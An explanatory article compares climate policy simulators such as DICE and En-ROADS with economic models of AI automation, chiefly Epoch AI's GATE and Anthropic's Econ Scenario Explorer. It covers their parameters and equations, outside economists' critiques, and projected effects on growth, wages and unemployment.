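# Lessons from climate policy simulators for interactive economic models of AI automation

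## What are policy simulators, and what do climate and AI models have in common?

A policy simulator is an interactive computer model of something that governments try to influence, such as the climate or the labour market. The user changes an input, usually by moving a slider on a web page, and sees new results at once. The longest-established examples are in climate policy. In En-ROADS, which models the world's energy system and climate, a user can put a price on carbon and watch the projected temperature for 2100 fall. Similar tools for artificial intelligence (AI) have appeared since 2025. One is the Econ Scenario Explorer, part of *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that the AI developer Anthropic published in September 2026. Users enter how capable they expect AI to become and how widely they expect people to use it, and the simulator shows figures for American growth,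 wages and unemployment in 2030.

Such tools usually run on an integrated assessment model, which links a physical or technical system to a model of the economy. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, define the term even more broadly, as any approach that combines knowledge from two or more fields in one framework. A model's parameters are the numbers it needs as inputs. The builder picks a default value for each parameter, which applies unless the user changes it.

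### From emissions to damages, and from chips to wages

The best-known climate model of this type is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. It is small enough to follow step by step. The world economy uses capital and labour to produce output, which emits carbon dioxide that builds up in the atmosphere and raises the temperature. Warming then reduces output by an amount calculated with an equation called the damage function. In the 2023 version, the share of output lost is 0.003467 times the square of the warming in °C, or about 3.1 per cent at 3 °C and 12.5 per cent at 6 °C. The model represents policy as spending on emission cuts and compares the cost with the damage the cuts avoid. Barrage and Nordhaus put the cost of cutting emissions to zero at 11 per cent of world output in 2020, falling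 to 2.7 per cent by 2100.

*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, takes both its label, "integrated assessment model", and its structure from climate models. It was built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the model, investment in chips and in research on better hardware and software increases "effective compute", the amount of calculation available for training and running AI systems, adjusted for improvements in software. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks in the economy and lets more copies of it work on each. Output rises as a result, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

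GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates, a gap that Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations. The Anthropic tool covers the other end of the chain. Its technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), describes a model in which the user supplies AI's abilities instead of having them calculated from investment. The model then works out how much office and professional work passes from people to machines, how many displaced workers must look for jobs elsewhere, and how the gains divide between wages and the owners of capital. In the most extreme of the report's three scenarios, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030. The scenarios follow from stated assumptions, and the report attaches no probability to any scenario.

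Climate and AI models differ in their feedback loops. In DICE, warming shrinks the economy a little, and a smaller economy emits less, which slightly limits further warming. In GATE, a larger economy funds more AI, which enlarges the economy again, so a modest difference in an early assumption can grow with each cycle. The Econ Scenario Explorer omits this loop because AI's abilities follow the path the user enters.

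AI tools appeared about three decades after their climate counterparts. In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2017) traces the climate models to energy models of the 1970s, to which economists first added emissions calculations and later a carbon cycle and a small climate model.

| Date | Model or tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Energy models | Project energy demand and technology over long periods |
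| 1992 | DICE, first published version | Joins a model of economic growth to the climate |
| 2019 | En-ROADS, public release | Lets anyone test climate policies in a web browser |
| 2023 | Davidson's "compute-centric" model | Derives the speed of automation from growth in computing power |
| March 2025 | GATE | Joins AI investment, automation and growth, with a web interface |
| September 2026 | Econ Scenario Explorer, version 1.0 | Turns users' expectations about AI into growth, wages and unemployment |

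### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution across tasks, written σ, matters a great deal in the AI models and has no close climate counterpart. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent.

Take a clinic whose output depends equally on two tasks, diagnosis and nursing, and suppose that AI multiplies the amount of diagnosis by ten while nursing stays as it was. If σ is close to zero, the clinic treats no more patients than before, because each patient needs a fixed amount of both. If σ is 0.5, output rises 1.8 times. At σ = 1 it rises 3.2 times, and at σ = 2 it rises 4.3 times. The formula behind these figures is

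Y = (½·a^ρ + ½·b^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where a and b are the amounts of the two tasks. (At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of a times b.) The value 1 marks a boundary. Below it, the scarce task holds everything back: at σ = 0.5, even unlimited diagnosis would only double the clinic's output. Above it, enough diagnosis can carry output to any level, however few nurses there are.

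GATE uses the parameter ρ, and Epoch AI gives a similar example. If ρ is −0.5, so that σ is about 0.67, unlimited labour in a third of all tasks multiplies the economy's combined labour input by 2.25. (Output rises by less unless capital grows too.) The multiplier is about 1.9 at GATE's default of −0.65, and 1.1 and 7.6 at the two ends of the range open to users, −5 and −0.2. So one slider that few users will have a view on determines whether automating a third of tasks barely changes the economy or transforms it. Korinek and colleagues fix σ at 0.5 and acknowledge that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. The explorer's questions to the user do not cover σ.

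### Four kinds of input

All sliders look alike on a screen, but they can represent different kinds of things, and a user who mistakes one kind for another will misread the result.

A policy lever stands for something a decision-maker can choose, so research cannot discover its "true" setting. The usual climate example is a carbon tax. In GATE, a user can impose a tax on AI hardware or a cap on the largest training runs, the long computations in which an AI system learns from data.

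Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is an uncertain fact, meaning that it has a true value nobody yet knows well. *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy* (Mastrandrea 2009) compared how three models handled it. At the time, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C and a best estimate of 3 °C. DICE used the single value 3 °C, PAGE drew values between 1.5 and 5 °C, and FUND used a distribution with a mean of 2.85 °C. The averages were close, but DICE's standard run did not show readers that the number was uncertain. The equivalent in GATE is the amount of effective compute at which AI could perform essentially every task in the economy. The evidence for that amount is far thinner, because no one has observed such a system.

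Value judgements are about what should count, and how much. DICE uses two to weigh generations against each other. Pure time preference is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later, and curvature is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. GATE has a matching pair, a discount rate with a default of 5 per cent a year and a curvature of 1.45. These judgements are hard to separate from facts. Barrage and Nordhaus call the two DICE numbers "normative parameters", but choose them so that the model reproduces market interest rates and returns. They lowered pure time preference from 1.5 to 1 per cent when market rates fell. Someone who sees the number as an ethical position would have no reason to change it on those grounds.

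Structural assumptions are built into a model's equations, so users cannot change them unless the builder provides a switch. In DICE, damages depend on the level of warming but not its speed. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the damage equation for 1 to 4 °C and attach a "warning label" to its use at higher temperatures. In GATE, ρ must stay below zero, which keeps σ below 1, so users cannot model a case where plentiful AI work easily substitutes for scarce human work. Epoch AI did provide a switch for another structural assumption. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks, but users can instead assume that they never move.

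Another way to sort inputs is XLRM, a scheme from the research organisation RAND that separates outside uncertainties, policy levers, relationships inside the model, and measures of success. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) lists parameter, scenario and structural uncertainty among the most prominent categories in the climate literature. Those categories suit a modeller who wants to know how wrong the results might be, but they are less useful for sorting sliders, because a carbon tax and a moral weight on future people can both count as "parameters".

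The confusion has practical consequences. Mastrandrea cites a survey of 211 estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimates ranged from slightly below zero to several hundred dollars. A minister who sees only this range cannot tell whether the experts disagree about the atmosphere, the economy or what people today owe future generations.

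### Searching for the best path, or tracing a given one

Barrage and Nordhaus distinguish policy optimisation models, which search for the best course of action, from policy evaluation models, which only calculate the consequences of a given one.

DICE belongs mainly to the first class. The modeller defines welfare as the total wellbeing people get from consumption, with later generations discounted, and the computer searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that maximises it. GATE works the same way. An imaginary social planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise the discounted value of consumption for one representative household.

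According to Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Simulator Science*, En-ROADS starts from conditions in 1990 and calculates forward to 2100 through about 21,000 equations, which takes 60 milliseconds each time a user moves a slider. It doesn't search for the best policy, so users judge the outcome themselves. The Econ Scenario Explorer is the same type of model. Its firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, but nobody in the model decides how much AI there should be.

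An optimising model can also run with policies fixed in advance or with constraints on its search for the best policy. Nordhaus reports a DICE run in which the unconstrained optimum implied a carbon price of $35 a ton in 2020. When he required warming to stay below 2.5 °C, the price rose to $229. Both prices are optimal under their own conditions, so readers need to know the constraints to interpret an "optimal" price.

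In an optimising model, value judgements also change the forecast. If a GATE user lowers the discount rate for moral reasons, the planner gives more weight to the future and invests more in AI, so the model predicts earlier automation. No setting in the Econ Scenario Explorer both expresses a value judgement and changes the forecast.

In a standard defence of the practice, Barrage and Nordhaus point out that an optimum can be read either as a welfare ideal or as a simulation of what competitive markets would do. Epoch AI relies on the second reading when it suggests that GATE's path may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive. It also notes a substantial upward bias, because the planner takes into account everything society gains from research, whereas a private firm captures only part of that gain and so invests less. An optional setting in GATE scales research incentives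 down to correct for this. As a welfare ideal, GATE's optimum is narrow because the model has a single representative household, so it cannot show some people losing their livelihoods while average consumption rises.

### Where the comparison is weak

Climate science gives climate policy models a foundation that AI models lack. Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change Mitigation*, note that climate models rest on physical principles and that scientists test them against long records, such as global temperatures from 1850 to 2005. The economic side has no similar foundation, because human preferences change and decision-makers may react to a model's results in ways that undo the relationships built into it. When modellers do check the detailed energy and land-use models against history, the tests tend to cover short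 periods and narrow topics. The paper's examples include energy use in American buildings from 1995 to 2010 and the Indian economy's response to higher oil prices from 2003 to 2006.

Nordhaus reviewed 25 years of revisions to DICE and found that the large ones came mostly from the economic parts of the model, while the environmental parts changed much less. The economic parts, which have proved less reliable, are also where AI models most resemble climate models.

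Economic models of AI can draw on some measured regularities. Epoch AI builds on evidence that AI performance improves predictably with computing power, and that the computation needed for a given result has halved roughly every 9 to 16 months. But there is no long record of how performance on tests translates into the share of the economy's work that AI can take over. Climate Interactive can compare En-ROADS with measured energy use and temperatures from 1990 to 2020, while Korinek and colleagues start from 2024. They note that the muted effects on employment so far are consistent with both a future of modest change and the early stage of an extreme one.

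The sliders differ too. En-ROADS is mainly for testing policies, and many of its uncertain parameters sit in a separate "Assumptions" view. In Anthropic's explorer, users instead set five beliefs about the world: what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make them, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new job. The explorer leaves out policy responses, so users learn what their own expectations imply rather than what a policy such as a carbon price might achieve. An official who wanted to test a retraining programme in the explorer could only shorten the time that displaced workers spend looking for a job, and would have to guess beforehand by how much. GATE lies between the two, with a few levers among dozens of technical and economic parameters.

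## How does the GATE model turn spending on AI into automation and growth?

GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). They feed three linked modules covering computing power, automation and output. The model treats the world as one economy and runs in one-year steps from 2025, starting with 3.6 billion workers, $450 trillion of ordinary capital and $110 trillion of yearly output.

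### From money to effective compute

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip many companies have used to train AI, costs about $40,000 and performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. A dollar spent on such chips therefore buys about 10^18 FLOP a year, and Epoch AI uses that figure as GATE's starting point.

Research on chips and algorithms adds to effective compute as well. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful at once, whereas better hardware helps only as firms install new chips. Hardware and software research otherwise follow the same equation. For hardware it is

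growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · R^λ,

where H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent progress (27.5 per cent a year for hardware and 70 per cent for software). The exponent λ measures how far researchers get in each other's way. At its default of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about a tenth. The exponent φ makes further gains harder to find as efficiency rises.

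The ratio λ/φ is the return to research. Once spending and efficiency are both growing steadily, efficiency grows by λ/φ per cent for each 1 per cent of growth in spending. In the model's online documentation, Epoch AI sets the ratio at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. According to the documentation, growth keeps accelerating if the ratio stays above 1, while below 1 progress slows even if investment keeps rising. Estimates for various kinds of software range from 0.5 to 3, so it is unclear whether the ratio for AI software is above or below 1.

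Progress also slows as it approaches a ceiling. By default, hardware can become 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software 10,000 times. The hardware ceiling comes from estimates of how little energy today's type of chip could ever use. Epoch AI calls the software ceiling "highly speculative", and the paper gives it as 10,000 in a table but 100,000 in the text.

When demand for chips grows faster than factories can expand, buyers have to pay more. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost that depends on an exponent (4 by default) and a timescale (two years). In the model, buyers who add half as many chips in a year as already exist pay 3.75 times the normal price on average. This rises to 10 times if they add as many as already exist, and 39 times if they add twice as many. Some evidence supports the timescale, since 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020 took about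 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. The exponent is a judgement by Epoch AI, which followed common practice in using 2 for ordinary capital but chose a higher number for chips because their supply chain is harder to expand.

### From compute to automated tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training and inference (running the trained system to do work). Training mainly determines which tasks AI can do, and inference determines how much of each task it does.

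At the start of the simulation, the largest training run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. AI can do every task in the economy once training reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP, about 60 billion times as much. Epoch AI takes this threshold from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Users can set the threshold anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

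The "FLOP gap" is the distance between the training run at which automation starts to spread and the one at which it is complete. GATE expresses it as a percentage of the distance from the initial run to full automation, with both distances counted in powers of ten. At the default of 55 per cent, the automated share of tasks stays at its initial 10 per cent until training compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP. Each tenfold increase then automates another 15 per cent of all tasks. With a gap of 40 per cent, automation starts to spread later, at about 10^32.2 FLOP, and each tenfold increase automates another 21 per cent of all tasks. With a gap of 80 per cent, it starts to spread at about 10^27.9 FLOP, and each tenfold increase automates another 10 per cent.

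Extra inference can make up for a smaller training run, because a system can solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training, and extra inference can substitute for at most a roughly 316-fold increase in training. By the paper's equations, automation therefore starts to spread once the largest training run reaches roughly 10^28 effective FLOP, only about 230 times the starting value. This helps explain why the default simulation takes off so early.

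Inference also supplies what Epoch AI calls "digital workers". The number working on a task equals the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person's work for a year. Epoch AI sets that requirement between 10^15 FLOP for the easiest task, based loosely on early software for reading printed characters, and 10^24 FLOP for the hardest, based on an estimate for the human brain. The 10^28 FLOP a year available at the start would supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task but only 10,000 for the hardest, even if AI could already do it.

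Tasks in GATE differ only in difficulty. The model has no separate category for physical work, so the same curve covers accounting and mining, and it leaves out the robots that automating a mine would require.

| Parameter | Default | Range open to users |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance to full automation | 55% | 40% to 80% |
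| Exponent on research spending (λ), hardware and software | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| Exponent of adjustment costs for chips | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Timescale of adjustment costs for chips | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Highest possible software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 10,000 | 50 to 100 million |
| Gap in running cost between easiest and hardest task | 10^9 | 10^7 to 10^11 |

In Epoch AI's experience, the results depend most on the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. Adjustment costs and most of the standard economic parameters matter less.

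### From automation to output, and back to investment

The third module combines the work of people and digital workers into a single labour input, L, and combines that with ordinary capital, K:

Y = A · L^0.65 · K^0.35.

Doubling L alone raises output Y by 57 per cent, and doubling both inputs doubles it. Tasks combine into L with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the tasks that only people can do limit L. Users can add a third input that nobody can increase, such as land, but its default weight is zero. AI can replace workers, and part of the output funds research on chips and algorithms. But because the productivity term A is constant, the model leaves out AI discoveries such as new drugs or better ways to run a factory.

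The planner then divides Y between consumption and investment so as to maximise one household's discounted wellbeing:

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt.

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth, β is the discount rate and η is curvature. A dollar spent on chips or research reduces consumption now and raises it later, and the planner invests as long as the later gain outweighs the current loss.

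No one can solve this problem with pen and paper, so the computer uses a method called gradient descent. It starts from a guess at five decisions for each of 160 years, 800 numbers in all, and adjusts them in small steps until the total stops rising. GATE shows users the first 80 years or so.

The planner starts to invest long before AI earns much because it knows that full automation is coming. Potlogea and Ho point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. Making machines able to do all that work sooner is therefore worth enormous sums, even if chips cost ten times their normal price.

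### Three optional settings that slow the model down

By default, the planner is certain that AI will eventually do all tasks. The uncertainty setting lets the user list several possible limits on automation and give each a probability. In Epoch AI's example, investors begin with a 50 per cent chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30 per cent chance of a limit at 80 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of no limit. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the first possibility and put the other two at 55 and 45 per cent, although the updating formula in the paper would give 60 and 40. The true limit in the simulation is always the highest one on the user's list, so doubts about reaching it can delay investment but always turn out to be wrong.

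GATE represents research spillovers, the benefits that a firm's research brings to others, with a "wedge". The user sets the wedge between 2 and 20 (the default is 8), and the planner divides research spending by it when predicting what the spending will achieve. In the paper's solution method, the wedge affects only this prediction, so research works better than the planner expected. According to the online documentation, the wedge also lowers the true returns, which would make the setting more cautious.

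GATE's labour setting determines whether displaced workers all move to other tasks or never move. If AI does half of all tasks and the displaced workers move, each remaining task has twice as many people as before. If they don't move, each remaining task keeps its original workforce and the displaced workers drop out of the economy. With unlimited digital workers in the automated tasks, fixed ordinary capital and GATE's default elasticity, raising the automated share from 10 to 30 per cent increases output by 51 per cent if people move and by 29 per cent if they don't. Epoch AI considers neither extreme realistic, but the model has no intermediate option, such as a year of retraining.

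### Headline results and actual spending

Epoch AI released GATE on 21 March 2025 and reported that growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 per cent. Investment in computing could exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Even with modest returns to research, the world economy could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

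Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, found that growth in the default run may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold the economy back more. The calculation above shows why these tasks do not, since a 51 per cent increase in output over two years is growth of 23 per cent a year. Growth above 30 per cent, their threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

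They then switched on all three optional settings together, with a wedge of 10 and an even chance that AI could never do more than 30 per cent of tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year by the time AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak, and it became explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that the result is robust. It does hold with slower investment and with workers who cannot move, but it depends heavily on an assumption all these runs share, that enough compute will automate every task.

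The default run also produces growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call far too aggressive to be plausible. Its investment figures are even less realistic. At launch, Epoch AI reported that the default run immediately assigns 20 per cent of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put the figure for 2025 at 24 per cent, or $25 trillion.

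Epoch AI estimates that major AI firms invested about $200 billion in computing in 2024, or 0.2 per cent of world output. Spending would have had to rise 125-fold in one year to match the model's figure for 2025. If it had doubled in 2025 and again in 2026, it would have reached $800 billion, about a thirtieth of that figure. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for the Stargate data-centre project is 2 per cent of what the planner spends in its first year.

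Potlogea and Ho looked for the cause of the gap between the model's initial investment and actual spending. The research wedge on its own barely changes initial investment. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, still far more than actual spending. They suggest other reasons why investors might hold back, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even so, they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

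That inference is weak because no equation in GATE ties the first year's investment to what firms actually spend. The gap could equally mean that the model gives its planner too much information or makes automation too easy. When Epoch AI launched GATE, it listed the 20 per cent figure among the model's "unrealistic predictions" and attributed such errors to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment.

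### What Epoch AI warns users about

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as "conditional forecasts" that depend on the chosen settings and equations, not as its own view of the future. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns, such as investment that runs ahead of returns, and considers the exact numbers much less reliable. It warns that the solver can fail at some settings and advises users who see a strange result to change an input slightly and check whether the output jumps.

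GATE's known omissions could bias its projections in either direction. Epoch AI thinks the model may understate growth because its productivity term never changes. Leaving out robots and the supply of training data probably makes automation too fast. Ignoring delays in moving data between chips may do the same, since these delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. On the default settings, even with every possible software improvement and the maximum use of inference, full automation takes a physical training run of about 10^30 FLOP, which is within that range.

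GATE is also a poor guide to what happens after full automation. In the model, training compute is useful mainly because it automates more tasks, so spending on training falls to zero once every task is automated. Epoch AI notes that in reality there could still be reasons to train systems for work that no human can do.

### What outside economists made of it

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub knew of no earlier economic model that separated new hardware from new software in this way, and considered the distinction critical. Golub also praised the attention to physical limits and human bottlenecks, and recommended publication in an economics journal.

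Golub's main criticism is that the substitution parameter ρ stays constant throughout the simulation. AI that does routine work today can make experienced staff more valuable, while later systems may replace or supervise those staff. Golub suspects that such a change could alter many of the model's qualitative predictions. This matters because Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying broad patterns. The GATE paper acknowledges that a single constant is too simple.

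Golub also questioned the idea that society "accumulates" digital workers, since a digital worker is a program that someone switches on and off as needed. Society accumulates algorithms and chips, and Golub thinks macroeconomists would find the model easier to follow if it described production in those terms, though the dispute is partly about words. Golub also asked for a clearer explanation of why a larger AI system should be cheaper to run on a hard task, given that companies usually charge the most per unit of text for their largest systems.

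Golub pointed out that GATE's correction for research spillovers covers only benefits that firms fail to capture. AI research can also harm other people, for example by creating biological hazards or political instability, and firms have little reason to count those harms either. So it is not obvious that the world does too little AI research. This also weakens the case that actual investment is too low, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that such harms should be weighed against the benefits.

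In a second, harsher review, the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of world growth above 20 per cent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper barely changed their estimate. Growth on that scale would require large gains in nearly every sector within two years, including cleaning and mining by hand. Even if AI could immediately do all remote work, they argued, there would be too little time to build the machines needed to automate other work.

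They also tried the web tool, where reducing the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 per cent delayed the surge in output from 2027 to 2028. This worried them because nobody has good evidence for that number. With the most pessimistic settings they could find, world growth still reached 10 per cent in 2030. Benzell objected that a model should at least allow for a future without a take-off. The uncertainty setting partly addresses this objection. According to the online documentation, a user can rule out full automation by placing all the probability on a lower limit, although the paper requires at least one possibility in which AI automates everything.

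They also complained that the initial 10 per cent of automated tasks had no basis, but Epoch AI derives it from computing's past share of world output and a study of automation between 1987 and 2017. Their complaint about duplicated work is stronger. Rival laboratories repeat each other's training, which the model's planner never does, so Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five. On the default settings, that would lower the automated share by about 11 percentage points at any given level of total training compute while automation is spreading. As Benzell recognised, the delay might be only a year because computing power is growing so fast.

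Benzell and Fradkin valued GATE most as a way for technologists and economists to see each other's assumptions, and Benzell judged it "not quite a practical tool yet". Benzell's main proposal was to let users set the saving rate. Governments can change how much a country invests, for example by running deficits or funding an AI programme directly. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. GATE can't represent either effect because the preferences of one imaginary household determine all saving.

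## What does Anthropic's Econ Scenario Explorer ask its users, and what does it settle for them?

Users of the Econ Scenario Explorer set the spread of AI themselves, whereas GATE derives it from investment. The Explorer can therefore also show a future in which little changes. It covers only the United States and stops at the start of 2030, largely because Korinek and colleagues do not model advances in robotics.

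The model sorts American workers into two groups. About 62 per cent work in cognitive occupations ("knowledge work" in the explorer), which comprise management, the professions, sales and office jobs. The other 38 per cent include builders, drivers and cooks, whose work AI does not directly affect in the model. The paper puts healthcare practitioners, the official category that includes registered nurses, in the cognitive group, which users may not expect because Anthropic's page names nursing as a job that a displaced programmer might move to.

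### Five questions and the numbers behind them

The model divides each task, such as reviewing contracts, into instances, such as a single contract review. In each instance, AI can have no effect, help the worker, or replace the worker. The user's five answers determine how often each of these happens, how much AI saves, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

| Question | Parameter | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
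|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can AI do? | m, share of all work (by wages) within AI's reach | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Adoption: how much do people use it? | d, share of that work done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Productivity: how much does it help? | a, gain per instance, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Autonomy: how much does AI do by itself? | ψ, share of AI's work done without a worker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
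| Adjustment: how long does a new job take to find? | μ, effectiveness of a job search in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Korinek and colleagues also asked a sample of American adults these questions. Their rules for converting the answers show what each number means.

The survey asks about capability by listing eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Each task that the user expects AI to be able to do by 2030 adds the same amount to m. All eight together count as 95 per cent of cognitive work, or 59 per cent of all work. The three scenarios correspond to about three, four and seven tasks.

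Adoption starts at 0.10 in mid-2026. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only a few tasks, and not every time they do them.

The productivity number, a, is the natural logarithm of the speed-up. If AI halves the time a task takes, a is 0.69, and if it cuts the time to a quarter, a is 1.39. For autonomy, a task counts fully if AI does it alone, half if AI does most of it and a worker checks the result, and not at all if a worker does most of it with AI's help.

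Answers about adjustment are harder to translate into the model. Its unemployed workers look for jobs in both groups but search less effectively outside their own, and μ is the relative effectiveness of that outside search. Job changes between 2010 and 2019 imply a value of 0.17 for normal times. The survey says that a job search normally takes about three months and asks how long someone who loses a job to AI will need to find work in a new occupation. An answer of six months halves μ. By this rule, the scenarios correspond to searches of roughly 3, 6 and 13 months. The answer sets only how hard it is to search outside one's group, so workers in the model may take more or less time than the user enters, depending also on how many jobs each group advertises and how many other people are looking.

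### How small differences multiply

Multiplying m by d gives the share of all instances that people or machines perform with AI in 2030: 4, 12 and 30 per cent in the three scenarios. Multiplying again by a gives the average saving across all work:

- modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012
- substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054
- extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24

Each input differs by at most a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but when the inputs are multiplied together, the results differ by a factor of twenty. A user can therefore give fairly optimistic answers that each look reasonable and end up with a wildly optimistic projection for the economy.

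Labour earns 60 per cent of national income, so multiplying these products by 0.6 gives the approximate gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The results are 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 per cent, compared with 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent in the full model.

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes capital more profitable, so investors supply more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40 per cent of income, so the extra capital adds roughly 5 per cent to output, which is more than the productivity gain.

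Autonomy has almost no effect on the productivity gain, but it largely determines who receives the money. When a machine takes over an instance, the machine's owner receives what the worker used to earn for it, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. Machines take over 27 per cent of all the work that people did before AI in the extreme scenario, and 2 per cent in the modest one.

### The three scenarios in 2030

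The table compares each scenario with an economy that has no AI and grows by 2 per cent a year. The last column shows the median results Korinek and colleagues got when they ran the survey answers through the model.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
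| Average wage, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% | +2.6% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Wage in other jobs, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |

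The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth by 2030. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the 1990s boom, when growth reached 4.7 per cent. Labour's share of income falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. The model starts labour's share at 60 per cent, a conventional figure. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, workers' share had already fallen to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, but economists measure the share in several ways, so the two figures may not be comparable.

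In the extreme scenario, output that depends on cognitive work becomes plentiful while electricians and cooks remain scarce, so their wages rise by a third. Wages and employment both fall for cognitive workers, whose combined earnings end up 31 per cent below the path without AI. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, leaving total labour income 0.5 per cent higher, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a yearly transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level.

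### What the five questions leave out

The scenarios also differ in two settings that none of the questions covers: how many new cognitive tasks appear for each task AI takes over, and how quickly growing occupations advertise new jobs. One new task appears for every two that AI takes over in the modest scenario, one for every four in the substantial scenario, and none in the extreme scenario.

Korinek and colleagues held both settings at the substantial scenario's values when they ran the survey answers through the model. If the explorer does the same, a user who enters all five of the extreme scenario's answers will not get the extreme scenario. Under the paper's equations for an economy at full employment, labour's share of income would be about 50 per cent instead of 45, and about 16 per cent of cognitive workers would have to move to the other group instead of 23 per cent.

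A third omission, the elasticity of capital supply (ε), can reverse the result for wages. It measures how much the stock of capital grows when the return on it rises. As AI takes over work, firms need more chips and data centres. If investors supply them readily, most of the gain from AI goes to wages, but if capital stays scarce, its owners can charge more for it, which leaves less for workers.

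| Elasticity of capital supply (ε) | 1 | 3 (default) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Labour's share of income, extreme scenario | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

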